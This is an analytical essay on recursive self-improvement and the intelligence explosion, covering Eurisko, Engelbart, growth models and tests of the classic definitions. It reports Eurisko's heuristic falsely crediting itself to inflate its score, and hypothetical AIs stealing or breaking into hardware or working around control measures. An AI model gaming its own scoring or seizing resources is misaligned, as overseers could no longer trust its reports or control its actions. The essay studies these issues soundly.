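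*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, adds that the revised improver must be put into use. A robot that learns from failed attempts how to grasp cups more reliably has improved, but its training process hasn't changed. If the system also writes a better training routine, the process becomes recursive only once that routine is used in later training.

Liu and colleagues list the improver among the things an improver can change, along with the model, the scaffold and the environment. In their notation, the target X^(k) can be the improver I^(k). They also expect recursion to enhance the mechanisms that produce further gains, so a change to the improver must also make it better.

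*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) most clearly distinguishes an improver that gets better from one that uses its gains to improve itself. Its improver reads records of failures and writes a new procedure for avoiding them. The paper's first condition, R1, requires that the improver write better procedures for new failures after learning from earlier repairs than it did before. For the second condition, R2, the improver revises itself once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without it. The version revised with that knowledge must outperform both the other version and the improver that produced it.

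R2 needs both comparisons. Suppose the current improver writes procedures that succeed 60% of the time. If it revises itself using its new knowledge, the revised version's procedures succeed 58% of the time, compared with 55% if it revises itself without that knowledge. The knowledge led to a better revision, but the revised improver is still worse than the current one.

*From Grind to Grasp* requires gains of this kind to continue over several generations. In one of its examples, a procedure builds an index during each round, which reduces the work needed in the next. Undoing the first division in the index makes the next round take as much work as the previous one. This shows that the saving came from what the previous round had done, not from the later problems being easier.

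Recursion is rare by such strict standards. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* counts a change as recursive only if the revised process outperforms a frozen copy of the old one. It reports that most of the work it reviewed achieves self-improvement, but that few systems make a recursive update.

### Does the evaluator have to change too?

Chen and colleagues call recursive self-improvement open-ended only if the improver keeps getting better and there is no fixed external standard. They single out systems that modify their own evaluators. Yang takes nearly the opposite position, proposing a design in which the agent may change how it looks for improvements but cannot write to the evaluator, the audit records or the shutdown mechanism.

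There is a good argument for Chen and colleagues' condition. Once the postcode program reads all 1,000 test envelopes correctly, its score cannot improve, although it may still misread many other people's handwriting. It needs a harder test to keep improving, and if only people can supply one, its progress depends on them.

But a program can change its test without changing its goal. If the goal is to read handwriting, a harder set of envelopes measures it better, and a program that assembled such a set for itself would be improving its improver in the ordinary sense. If the program instead began scoring itself on how quickly it finished, it would have a different goal. Its later versions might then be faster but worse at reading handwriting, and it would be hard to say that the program had improved.

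The classic texts mostly keep the goal fixed. Mahoney uses one goal for a whole sequence of programs, a Gödel machine evaluates any new utility function by its old one, and Yampolskiy thinks the goals may have to stay the same. Yudkowsky is the most explicit. In his debate with Hanson, he said that a safe AI would have to get through "a billion sequential self-modifications" without altering its terminal values, meaning its ultimate goals. Since he made this a design requirement, he presumably did not think that fixed goals ruled out recursion.

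Good and Chalmers don't say what evaluator their machines would use, so they support neither side. On balance, the older works fit the view that recursion requires a changing improver but not a changing goal. Chen and colleagues describe a special case, and they have a practical reason to separate it from the rest, because they think closed loops that modify their own evaluators pose the greatest safety risks.

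### Eurisko's heuristics

Eurisko, the best-known early attempt to build a program that improves its own improver, grew out of the failure of its predecessor, AM. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. AM used these to discover numbers, arithmetic and primes. But Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after about 200 discoveries, the share of good ones fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

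Lenat suspected that AM's heuristics, written for sets, were poor guides to number theory. He added some new ones by hand, and the share of good discoveries rose slightly. In Yudkowsky's terms, AM's content base had grown while its improver stayed the same.

The obvious remedy was to let the program work on heuristics the way it worked on mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this had seemed straightforward. It turned out to be much harder, for a reason that applies to any system that edits itself. AM represented each concept as a piece of code in the programming language LISP and made small changes to that code. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that these changes often produced another meaningful concept. For example, changing "has exactly two divisors" to "has exactly three divisors" turns the definition of a prime into that of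 the square of a prime.

In heuristics written in LISP, the same kinds of change almost always made a useful rule useless, and often worse than useless. Lenat had to design a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a small change usually gave a sensible new rule. Eurisko could then move from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded from this that a discovery program needs a close connection between the form of its representations and their meaning.

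Making an improver editable therefore isn't enough, because nearly all possible edits may be bad. Eurisko could make useful edits largely because Lenat himself had improved the language they were written in.

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players each design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. After some 10,000 simulated battles, it settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Its human opponents typically fielded about twenty agile ships with lighter armour. Eurisko easily won the 1981 national tournament. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only a week or so ahead. Lenat said this would not have been enough time in the first year, but the heuristics Eurisko had already learned carried over to the new rules, and it won again.

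The second win is weak evidence that Eurisko had become a better improver. It found a good design for a new problem in less time, but some of what carried over may have been knowledge about Traveller, such as the value of armour, rather than knowledge about how to search for designs. Lenat had learned things too. He left the program running overnight, then encouraged its promising ideas and weeded out mistakes in the morning, and he credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. To isolate the program's contribution, he would also have had to attempt the 1982 problem with the original heuristics.

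Eurisko could also interfere with its own scoring. Every concept had a number for its worth and a slot naming the heuristic that had created it. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic only found the most valuable new concepts and entered itself as their creator. This improved Eurisko by its own measure without making it any better.

Eurisko's gains eventually ran out. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but that each of its improvements had led to too few others. He blamed its search method. Its changes came from either blind mutation or simple rules, and it lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most possibilities.

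Hanson objected that Lenat had a different explanation, that the program knew too little. Lenat had acted on it by starting Cyc, a project to write down an enormous amount of everyday knowledge by hand for AI systems to use. Hanson found this reasonable and thought Eurisko's admirers should take its inventor's lesson seriously. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's knowledge was fake because its statements were only labels to the machine, and he compared Cyc to a dictionary program.

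Lenat's explanation implies that the same Eurisko with far more knowledge would have kept improving, while Yudkowsky's implies that it would have stalled anyway. Eurisko's history doesn't show who was right, but both explanations allow that a program can have all the access it needs to its own heuristics and still run out of useful changes. Lenat's results include heuristics that helped the system discover heuristics, so for a while Eurisko probably was a reinvested improver, though a weak one that needed a lot of help.

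### Engelbart's tools

Douglas Engelbart's improver consisted mostly of people. In 1962 he proposed using computers to help people think, and he later led a team that built tools partly so it could build better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

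In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson treated Engelbart's team as a test of the idea that a small group could race ahead by improving its own means of improvement. The conditions looked ideal, because Engelbart had understood before almost anyone else what computers could do for a team like his, and he had skilled people working on it for years. Yet the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

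Yudkowsky replied that the project was "insufficiently recursive", because most of the work of inventing things happens in the brain, and Engelbart could only improve what surrounded it. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make a writer 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of writing consists of dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the writer would still have to come up with good sentences and arguments in the old way.

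The team also depended on progress made elsewhere, such as in computer hardware. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky said the outcome would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

This is a plausible account of why Engelbart's team did not take off, but it leaves the meaning of "recursive" unclear. The team made tools that were at least slightly better for building tools, then used them to build more, so it was a reinvested improver. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky sometimes defined recursion mathematically, as a change in the equation for growth, and sometimes just meant a loop in which two things help each other. Hanson said that a process either is or isn't recursive under the mathematical definition, so Engelbart's couldn't be "not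 recursive enough".

Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a matter of degree, and that we should ask how much a system's output affects its later progress. In his earlier comparison, the investor who buys a single bond has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once. Buying another $100 of bonds every year wouldn't be enough either, because he would still buy only $100 of bonds after a $10,000 windfall, and the windfall would make no lasting difference to his income. If he habitually invested half of any money he received, the windfall would raise his income for years.

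The same test would work for Engelbart. We could imagine giving his team in 1968 the tools it would otherwise have had in 1978, and ask how much sooner it would have produced the next generation of tools. If the answer is a few weeks, the loop exists but hardly matters. Hanson's complaint is still fair, because the test measures a difference of degree, while the word "recursive" suggests a difference in kind. This is also a reason not to make too much of news that a system has improved its improver, unless we know by how much.

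### The part that stays fixed

A more basic objection is that no existing system is fully recursive, because each has an outermost loop that it can't change. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this is the search through the archive, and for the Self-Taught Optimizer, it includes the language model. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that goes further, since both the agent that does the tasks and the "meta agent" that changes it can be edited. But something still has to run the meta agent, and each time a designer makes another layer editable, there is another one outside it. If recursion requires the whole improver to be editable, then no system is recursive, and the term can't distinguish one system from another.

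The objection is partly mistaken, because an improver can take itself as its target, as the Self-Taught Optimizer does. It doesn't need the tower that the objection assumes, in which each improver works on the one below. Yudkowsky similarly argued that when an AI improves its own memory algorithm, designing its mind becomes one of the ordinary problems it works on instead of a separate job.

Self-application doesn't get rid of fixed parts, though. Something has to execute the program, and some rule has to determine which version to keep.

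A better reply is that how much a fixed part limits improvement depends on how much of the work of improvement the system can edit. Suppose one system takes 100 hours to complete a cycle. It spends 90 of them finding its weaknesses and writing changes, using methods it can edit, and 10 on a fixed testing procedure. If it makes the editable part twice as fast, the cycle takes 55 hours, and further improvements could cut the time almost to 10. Suppose another system also takes 100 hours, but can edit only the methods that account for 10 of them. Making those twice as fast saves five hours, and further self-editing can't bring the cycle below 90.

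Both systems edit their improvers, and both have a fixed outer loop. But one could eventually run its cycles nearly ten times as fast, while the other could run them only about 11% faster. According to Yudkowsky, Engelbart's team was much more like the slower system, with human brains as the part it couldn't edit.

The hours a part takes are only a rough guide to how much it contributes to improvement. A rule for keeping the higher-scoring version takes almost no time to run, but a bad rule could discard every promising change. We therefore also have to ask whether the system would find better improvements if it could change the fixed part.

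The Self-Taught Optimizer probably falls short of full recursive self-improvement, because its frozen language model supplies nearly all the ideas for new code. It is still closer to full recursion than a system that can't edit its improver.

This view also allows for recursion in just one component, as does *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. A robot system might write better reward code, which scores the robot's attempts during training, then keep that code and use it to train the next version. This narrow loop could matter a good deal if poor scoring had been the robot's main limitation, but it would matter very little if the main limitation was a weak gripper.

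### When a better coder is a better improver

In most fields, doing a task and improving the system that does it are different skills. A robot that has learned to grasp cups is no better at rewriting its training code. Coding agents are an exception, as the *Darwin Godel Machine* paper argues, because rewriting a coding agent is a coding task. Eurisko had a small version of this advantage. When Lenat gave it concepts about LISP, the language it was written in, it made parts of itself more efficient.

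The skills that coding tests measure only partly overlap with those needed for self-improvement. A coding test might give an agent a description of a bug and then check whether the bug is gone. An agent trying to improve itself has to work out for itself what is wrong, using many failed attempts as evidence, and then judge whether a change will help with tasks it hasn't seen. An agent could therefore be excellent at making changes it is told to make but poor at deciding which changes to make.

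Whether a higher task score is evidence of a better improver depends first on where the gain came from. An agent that gets faster at finding the right file in a large codebase will probably also navigate its own code faster. If it has only learned the quirks of web software that appears in half the test problems, its score will rise just as much, but it will be no better at editing itself.

In recursive self-improvement, the agent that got better must also make the next change. If a separate, fixed model writes all the edits, the agent's new skill plays no part in them. Gong and colleagues apply similar reasoning to A Self-Improving Coding Agent, a system that revised its own control code and reportedly scored higher on benchmarks. They say that whether this was recursive development depends on how the revisions affected the system's later updates.

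Even then, coding skill may not be what limits the pace or quality of improvement. If an agent writes a change in an hour and then needs a week to test it, better coding skill will hardly speed up the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that a change to one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's overall ability to do research.

Finally, the gain has to be real. A system that tries many versions of itself and keeps the top scorer will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose it creates 100 equally good versions, each with an even chance of solving any given problem. On a test of 100 problems, the average score will be about 50, but the top scorer will probably get around 62. On a fresh set of problems, that same version would score about 50. If the system skipped this second test, it could report a gain of 12 points without having improved at either coding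 or self-improvement.

When these conditions hold, a task gain is reasonable evidence of a better improver. The evidence is stronger if the new tasks resemble self-improvement, such as finding out why an unfamiliar agent keeps failing, but it is still indirect. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* describes AIDE², a system reported to have produced a series of better research agents, with gains that carried over to held-out tasks. However, its outer improver had not been decisively shown to be better than a strong baseline. A more direct check is to have the old and new improvers work on the same agent and compare the results.

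An improver can also get better while its task score stays the same. For example, an agent might find a way to test its changes with a tenth of the compute. It would solve no more problems than before, but with the same total compute it could test ten times as many changes to itself.

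## When recursion becomes an explosion

Recursive self-improvement requires gains that help to produce further gains, and an explosion also requires enough of them. An agent that learns to test its changes with a tenth of the compute has become better at improving itself, but this won't lead to an explosion if it soon runs out of changes worth testing.

Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. Yudkowsky borrowed this quantity from Fermi's reactor in the 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. If all improvements are the same size, one improvement leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and grows without limit when k is 1 or above.

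| k | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 51 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 1,281 | No limit |

Improvements lead to further improvements in every row, but in the top two the process fades. Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler, whose gains levelled off at 25%, has a k of 0.2, and the series of gains that starts 10%, 5%, 2.5% has a k of 0.5. If we could measure improvements only roughly, it would be hard to tell a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.1 after five rounds.

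Self-improvement that fades can still be useful. Yudkowsky compares it to Fermi's reactor. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod a little further out, the neutron level climbed and then settled at a new, higher value, because stray neutrons kept starting chains of fissions and each chain died out. A seed AI with k below 1 would similarly multiply its programmers' work. At k = 0.9, they would get ten improvements in total for every one they made themselves, but if they stopped, the AI would soon stop improving too.

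A process can start with k above 1 and still not explode, because k can fall. Suppose each improvement triggers 1.2 more in the first round, 1.1 in the next, 1.0 in the one after, and so on down to zero as the easy ideas run out. The total, counting the first improvement, is about 8.4. A process with k fixed at 0.9 would produce a total of 10, although its k never reaches 1.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

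In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses k to describe three views of how much an AI gains by applying its intelligence to making itself more intelligent.

In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. Each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so k is below 1. Millions of artificial copies of von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would, and building them wouldn't be worth the cost. Faster chips would achieve so little that Intel would have no reason to build new factories.

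In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested what they discovered and earned, and this view assumes that the pattern will continue when computers replace human brains. No single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. Growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper, perhaps until the economy doubled every year or even every month. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed the description was fair.

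In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can quickly use its gains to improve itself further. Yudkowsky had argued against Hanson that people could never use the returns from farming or science to improve their own brains, so on this view an AI's growth should be much steeper than anything in human history. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to more hardware, and then becomes intelligent enough to design molecular machinery for making faster processors.

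These views draw on computer science, economic history and human evolution respectively, and none of that evidence is about AI improving AI. Whether self-improvement fizzles also depends on how the AI searches. In *Hard takeoff*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky discusses Michael Vassar's observation that people who study chess for longer seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the extra time, while a search program usually needs exponentially more time for the same gain. Yudkowsky attributes this to the chess computer Deep Blue searching through possible moves, while its opponent Garry Kasparov searched through patterns. If he is right, an AI that finds better abstractions could escape logarithmic returns, at least for a while.

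### Better designers and faster ones

The speed of a chain reaction depends on how soon each generation of neutrons follows the last, as well as on k. The neutron level in Fermi's reactor took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, and the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. His intelligence explosion therefore requires gains that an AI can reinvest promptly, such as better software, which it can install at once, rather than a better chip design, which a factory must first manufacture.

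A process can also shorten its own cycles. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's short 1996 version of this argument. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and AIs as good as human engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

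None of these AIs has to be more intelligent than the first. After ten doublings they would run 1,024 times as fast. Slightly less than four years would have passed, but by their own clocks they would have done only twenty years of work.

Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose own version is more detailed and more cautious. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, as c, and the computing power that a dollar buys as x:

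dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, the community's growth rate depends on R, the amount people spend on AI, and on how much computing each dollar buys. In the second, a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. The constant A is set so that a community of the original size halves the cost every four years, and one twice as large halves it every two. If a year's spending would buy a second community at the original prices, c reaches infinity in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5.

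Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold, and that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still expected a community at least 100 times as large after 11 years. His model describes the number of artificial researchers more than their speed, but the effect on the pace of research is similar.

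Chalmers points out that an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence are logically independent. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years to build and is 10% more intelligent than the last. A hundredfold gain then takes 49 generations, or 98 years. If each generation is also twice as fast, the same 49 generations take less than four years. If testing means that each generation still takes at least a month, they take about seven and a half years.

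### What kind of growth?

Ord's paper for Forethought examines how much depends on this minimum, which he calls a floor on the *generation time*. If there is a floor, a system can go through only a finite number of cycles before any given date, so it can't reach infinity by then, however large its gains. If the generation time instead shrinks towards zero quickly enough, the system can do so even with a fixed gain in each cycle. Ord calls growth that reaches infinity by a particular date *singular*, and he thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

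Growth can be very fast without being singular. Here are three processes that start at 100:

| Type of growth | Gain in each cycle | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained but steady | 10 points | 200 |
| Exponential | 10% | 259 |
| Faster than exponential | 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on | 6,704 |

If every cycle takes a month, none of these becomes infinite. Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several types of growth. Progress would be faster than exponential while AI took over the work and the cycles shortened from human to machine speed, then exponential at machine speed, and would finally level off.

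The classic definitions of an intelligence explosion require different types of growth. Steady growth would be enough for Good's and Mahoney's, since machines that gained ten points per generation would eventually far surpass humans. Yampolskiy's requires gains that get larger, as they do in exponential growth.

Chalmers's argument needs growth that is at least exponential from one generation to the next, but it doesn't have to accelerate, because he defines AI++ by a level of intelligence, not a growth curve. But in his later reply to critics, he describes an intelligence explosion as a "rapid" increase, and he originally predicted AI++ within decades of AI+. A process that takes 98 years would hardly qualify. The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so his argument also needs either short generations or larger gains.

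Yudkowsky sets the strictest condition for an explosion. The AI has to grow much faster than the world economy for long enough to leave everyone else behind, though he says in *Hard takeoff* that he doesn't mean its growth would literally reach infinity.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Even exponential growth is often too slow for this, since growth of 2% a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold gain. Most defenders therefore assume faster growth. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and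 approaches infinity at 18 months.

The growth must also last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and according to a well-known 1960 paper, it would be infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Thorstad cites projections that it will instead flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad thinks claims of sustained, very fast growth are extraordinary and so need correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

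The first is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, which leaves only the deeper and shrewder fish. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. AI researchers might be better than human ones at mastering a large body of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that good ideas would become harder for them to find too.

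Bottlenecks also limit growth. In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, so the whole can become at most ten times as fast. A self-editing system's fixed testing procedure is a similar bottleneck. Better hardware requires mines, factories and energy, and nobody can make all of those thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Physical limits are another obstacle. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more makes the circuits harder to power without overheating them.

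Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

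Good is the most vulnerable of the three authors to these objections, because he calls the explosion unquestionable without giving any argument about growth. Chalmers at least offers the example of Turing, but Thorstad replies that it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

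Bostrom's argument is the most detailed. He writes the rate at which intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of change = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, explains that optimization power should grow faster after a "crossover" point, when much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Recalcitrance might also fall. For example, engineers who had just produced the first computer emulation of a human brain could probably simplify it quickly. Thorstad accepts that this is plausible but sees no reason why such gains should continue all the way to superintelligence.

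The fraction shows how much the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, but only linearly if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does. So the feedback loop created by passing the crossover doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion.

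### More researchers in the pond

Defenders can accept that ideas get harder to find, because the number of researchers may grow fast enough to make up for it. Ord's Forethought paper sets out a standard model from economics:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

When economists apply this model to AI research, A is often how efficiently the AI uses its computers. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The higher β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. A λ below 1 means researchers duplicate work or get in one another's way, so doubling their number less than doubles progress.

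With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. But if AIs do the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much of it. Labour then equals AC, where C is the amount of computing, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is now faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23% when β is 0.5 and lowers it by 13% when β is 1.

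This is a serious answer to Thorstad. He is right that ideas get harder to find no matter who does the research, but in this model each discovery also adds more researchers. His figures on drugs and semiconductors therefore can't settle the question alone, because the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows. Thorstad notes that several defenders already build falling research productivity into their models. Ord points out, however, that the model describes an explosion in labour or efficiency, not in intelligence.

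In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson respond to scepticism like Thorstad's with their own model of when such growth would occur. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned its assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of useful researchers, since the copies would all be identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer. He argued that copies of her could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that hired the same number of people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company full of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots. In Ord's equation, shared blind spots would lower λ and make an explosion less likely.

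Software may offer a way around the hardware bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems could become dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing chips. Progress wouldn't have to wait for new factories, though it would still have to wait for training runs and experiments.

Progress can also be fast even when bottlenecks prevent an explosion. Thorstad's example allows a tenfold speed-up, and Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even if the growth curve kept its shape. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. This is a good reason to take recursive improvement seriously,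 but defending only the weak version means giving up the claim that the improvement must be explosive.

Thorstad's evidence of linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale, since the survey measured chess and Go performance in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which performance had consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, has grown this way, although it measures only certain kinds of task.

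Chalmers agrees that physical limits exist but thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near them. That leaves room for an explosion but doesn't show that one would happen. The process could stall much earlier, at the limits of a type of chip, a type of neural network or the available training data.

In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky tries to shift the burden of proof by arguing that once an AI works on its own algorithms, its progress should either stall or accelerate sharply. Only an "exactly right" law of diminishing returns, he says, would keep it gradual. A commenter objected that compound growth can have any rate, with no line between fast and slow. The claim is more plausible if it is about human timescales, as Yudkowsky explained it to another reader, because an AI could be far slower or far faster than us in many more ways than it could match our pace. But as that reader pointed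 out, people will do the early work and build the parts, which ties its progress to a human timescale at the start.

### A kind of system or a fact about returns?

We can often tell whether a system is recursive by examining how it works and testing whether its changes make it better at making further improvements, but we can't identify an explosive system this way.

In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then rents or breaks into far more computers. Each improvement now applies to perhaps 10,000 times as much computing, so it is likely to lead to more improvements than before. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile. The AI's k could rise from below 1 to above 1 without any change in its design.

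The economic model leads to the same conclusion. With the same λ and β, progress may slow down when a fixed human staff does the research and speed up when AIs do it. An AI's k may also be above 1 this year and fall below 1 next year, when the AI has used up the easiest ideas.

The design of the system still matters. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't fear Lenat's Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. An intelligent system can also change its own circumstances. Yudkowsky points out that an AI may look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, unlike uranium bricks, which won't try to push a control rod back out. Some systems could therefore explode in a wide range of circumstances, while others wouldn't explode under any.

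"Explosive" is best understood as describing a system's returns in particular circumstances over a particular period. Anyone who calls a system explosive should say how much computing power it has, how long its cycles take and how many improvements are left to find. The last is the hardest to know. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the returns curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later returns could be much better or worse.

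## Turning each definition into a test

Experiments can settle some of the narrower claims in the classic definitions, but measurements over a limited period can't settle whether an explosion will happen. In this table, "what would count against it" means evidence that a particular system doesn't meet the definition.

| | What to measure | What to compare it with | What would count against it | What no finite test can show |
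|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Performance on intellectual tasks | The best human at each task | One task at which a human does as well | That the machine wins at every task |
| Yudkowsky | Progress after the programmers leave | Progress of the same project with them | Progress dies away | That the AI will never stall |
| Chalmers | G of the best system a machine creates | The same for a machine with less G | Better machines repeatedly fail to create proportionately better ones | That a machine could not have created something better |
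| Yampolskiy | Gain per unit of effort in each cycle | Earlier cycles | A lasting fall in gains | That gains will never shrink |
| Schmidhuber | Whether the proof is valid and its axioms are true | Expected reward from keeping the old code | An invalid step or a false axiom | That no useful rewrite exists |
| Mahoney | Scores at each time limit | The previous program's scores | A score that falls when the program gets more time | That the newer program stays ahead |

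### Beating everyone at everything

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. If any human matches a machine at even one activity, the machine isn't ultraintelligent. Testing can't prove that a machine meets the definition, because there is always another activity to try.

Sampling helps a little. Suppose an examiner draws 300 tasks at random from a long list and the machine wins all of them. A machine that would lose on 1% of the list would do this only about one time in twenty, so the examiner can be fairly confident that this machine would lose on less than 1%. On a list of 10,000 tasks, though, that could still be almost 100 tasks, and designing machines could be one of them. The test also provides no evidence about activities missing from the list.

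A machine's failure must be repeatable to show that it doesn't meet Good's definition, since a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weaker one. Good doesn't say how large a margin "far surpass" requires, so an examiner would have to choose one beforehand, such as judges preferring the machine's work nine times out of ten.

Good's argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so an examiner could test that skill alone by giving the machine and the best human teams the same specification, money and time. A separate test is needed to show whether the machine can design one better than itself, because it can beat the human teams without doing so.

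### The best a machine could build

Chalmers defines G′ as the highest G that a machine could give to a system it creates, but an experiment shows only what the machine did create. If a machine with G = 100 builds one with G = 108, its G′ is at least 108. This shows that the machine can create something better than itself, which is half of what self-amplification requires. A hundred failures wouldn't prove that a machine can't do this, because the next attempt might succeed.

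The other half compares two machines, and lower bounds are much less useful for that. Suppose machine A has G = 100 and the best of its ten creations has 108, while machine B has G = 110 and the best of its ten has 120. B has 10% more G and its best creation is about 11% better, so design ability seems to rise in proportion. But if A could have reached 115 with better luck, B's advantage in design is only about 4%. If B could also have reached 130, its advantage is 13% and proportionality holds. Because the experiment doesn't establish the best that either machine could create, it neither confirms nor refutes the thesis.

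A failure is also hard to interpret, because an examiner can't immediately tell whether the machine lacked the ability, lacked the chips or didn't try.

The practical remedy is to measure what each machine creates on average from a fixed budget. An experiment can estimate this average, but it differs from G′, because a machine might do poorly with 100 hours of computing and brilliantly with 100,000. Calculating the ratios still requires a scale on which "10% better" has a clear meaning.

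Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for a limited number of generations, so a test of his claim would have a finite number of steps. But anyone who completed the test would already have built AI++ as he defines it.

### Removing the programmers

Yudkowsky's epochs suggest an experiment that needs no scale of intelligence, only a measure of the project's progress. Copy the whole project on a certain day and run three branches for six months on identical computers. In one branch the programmers and the AI continue together, in another the programmers work without the AI, and in the last the AI works alone. Here are some invented results, in points gained on a test:

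| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 20 | 21 | 22 | 63 |
| Programmers only | 14 | 14 | 14 | 42 |
| AI only | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

The programmers achieve 50% more with the AI than without it, but when they leave, the AI runs out of improvements within months. A company could truthfully report the 50% increase while its AI was nowhere near open-ended self-improvement.

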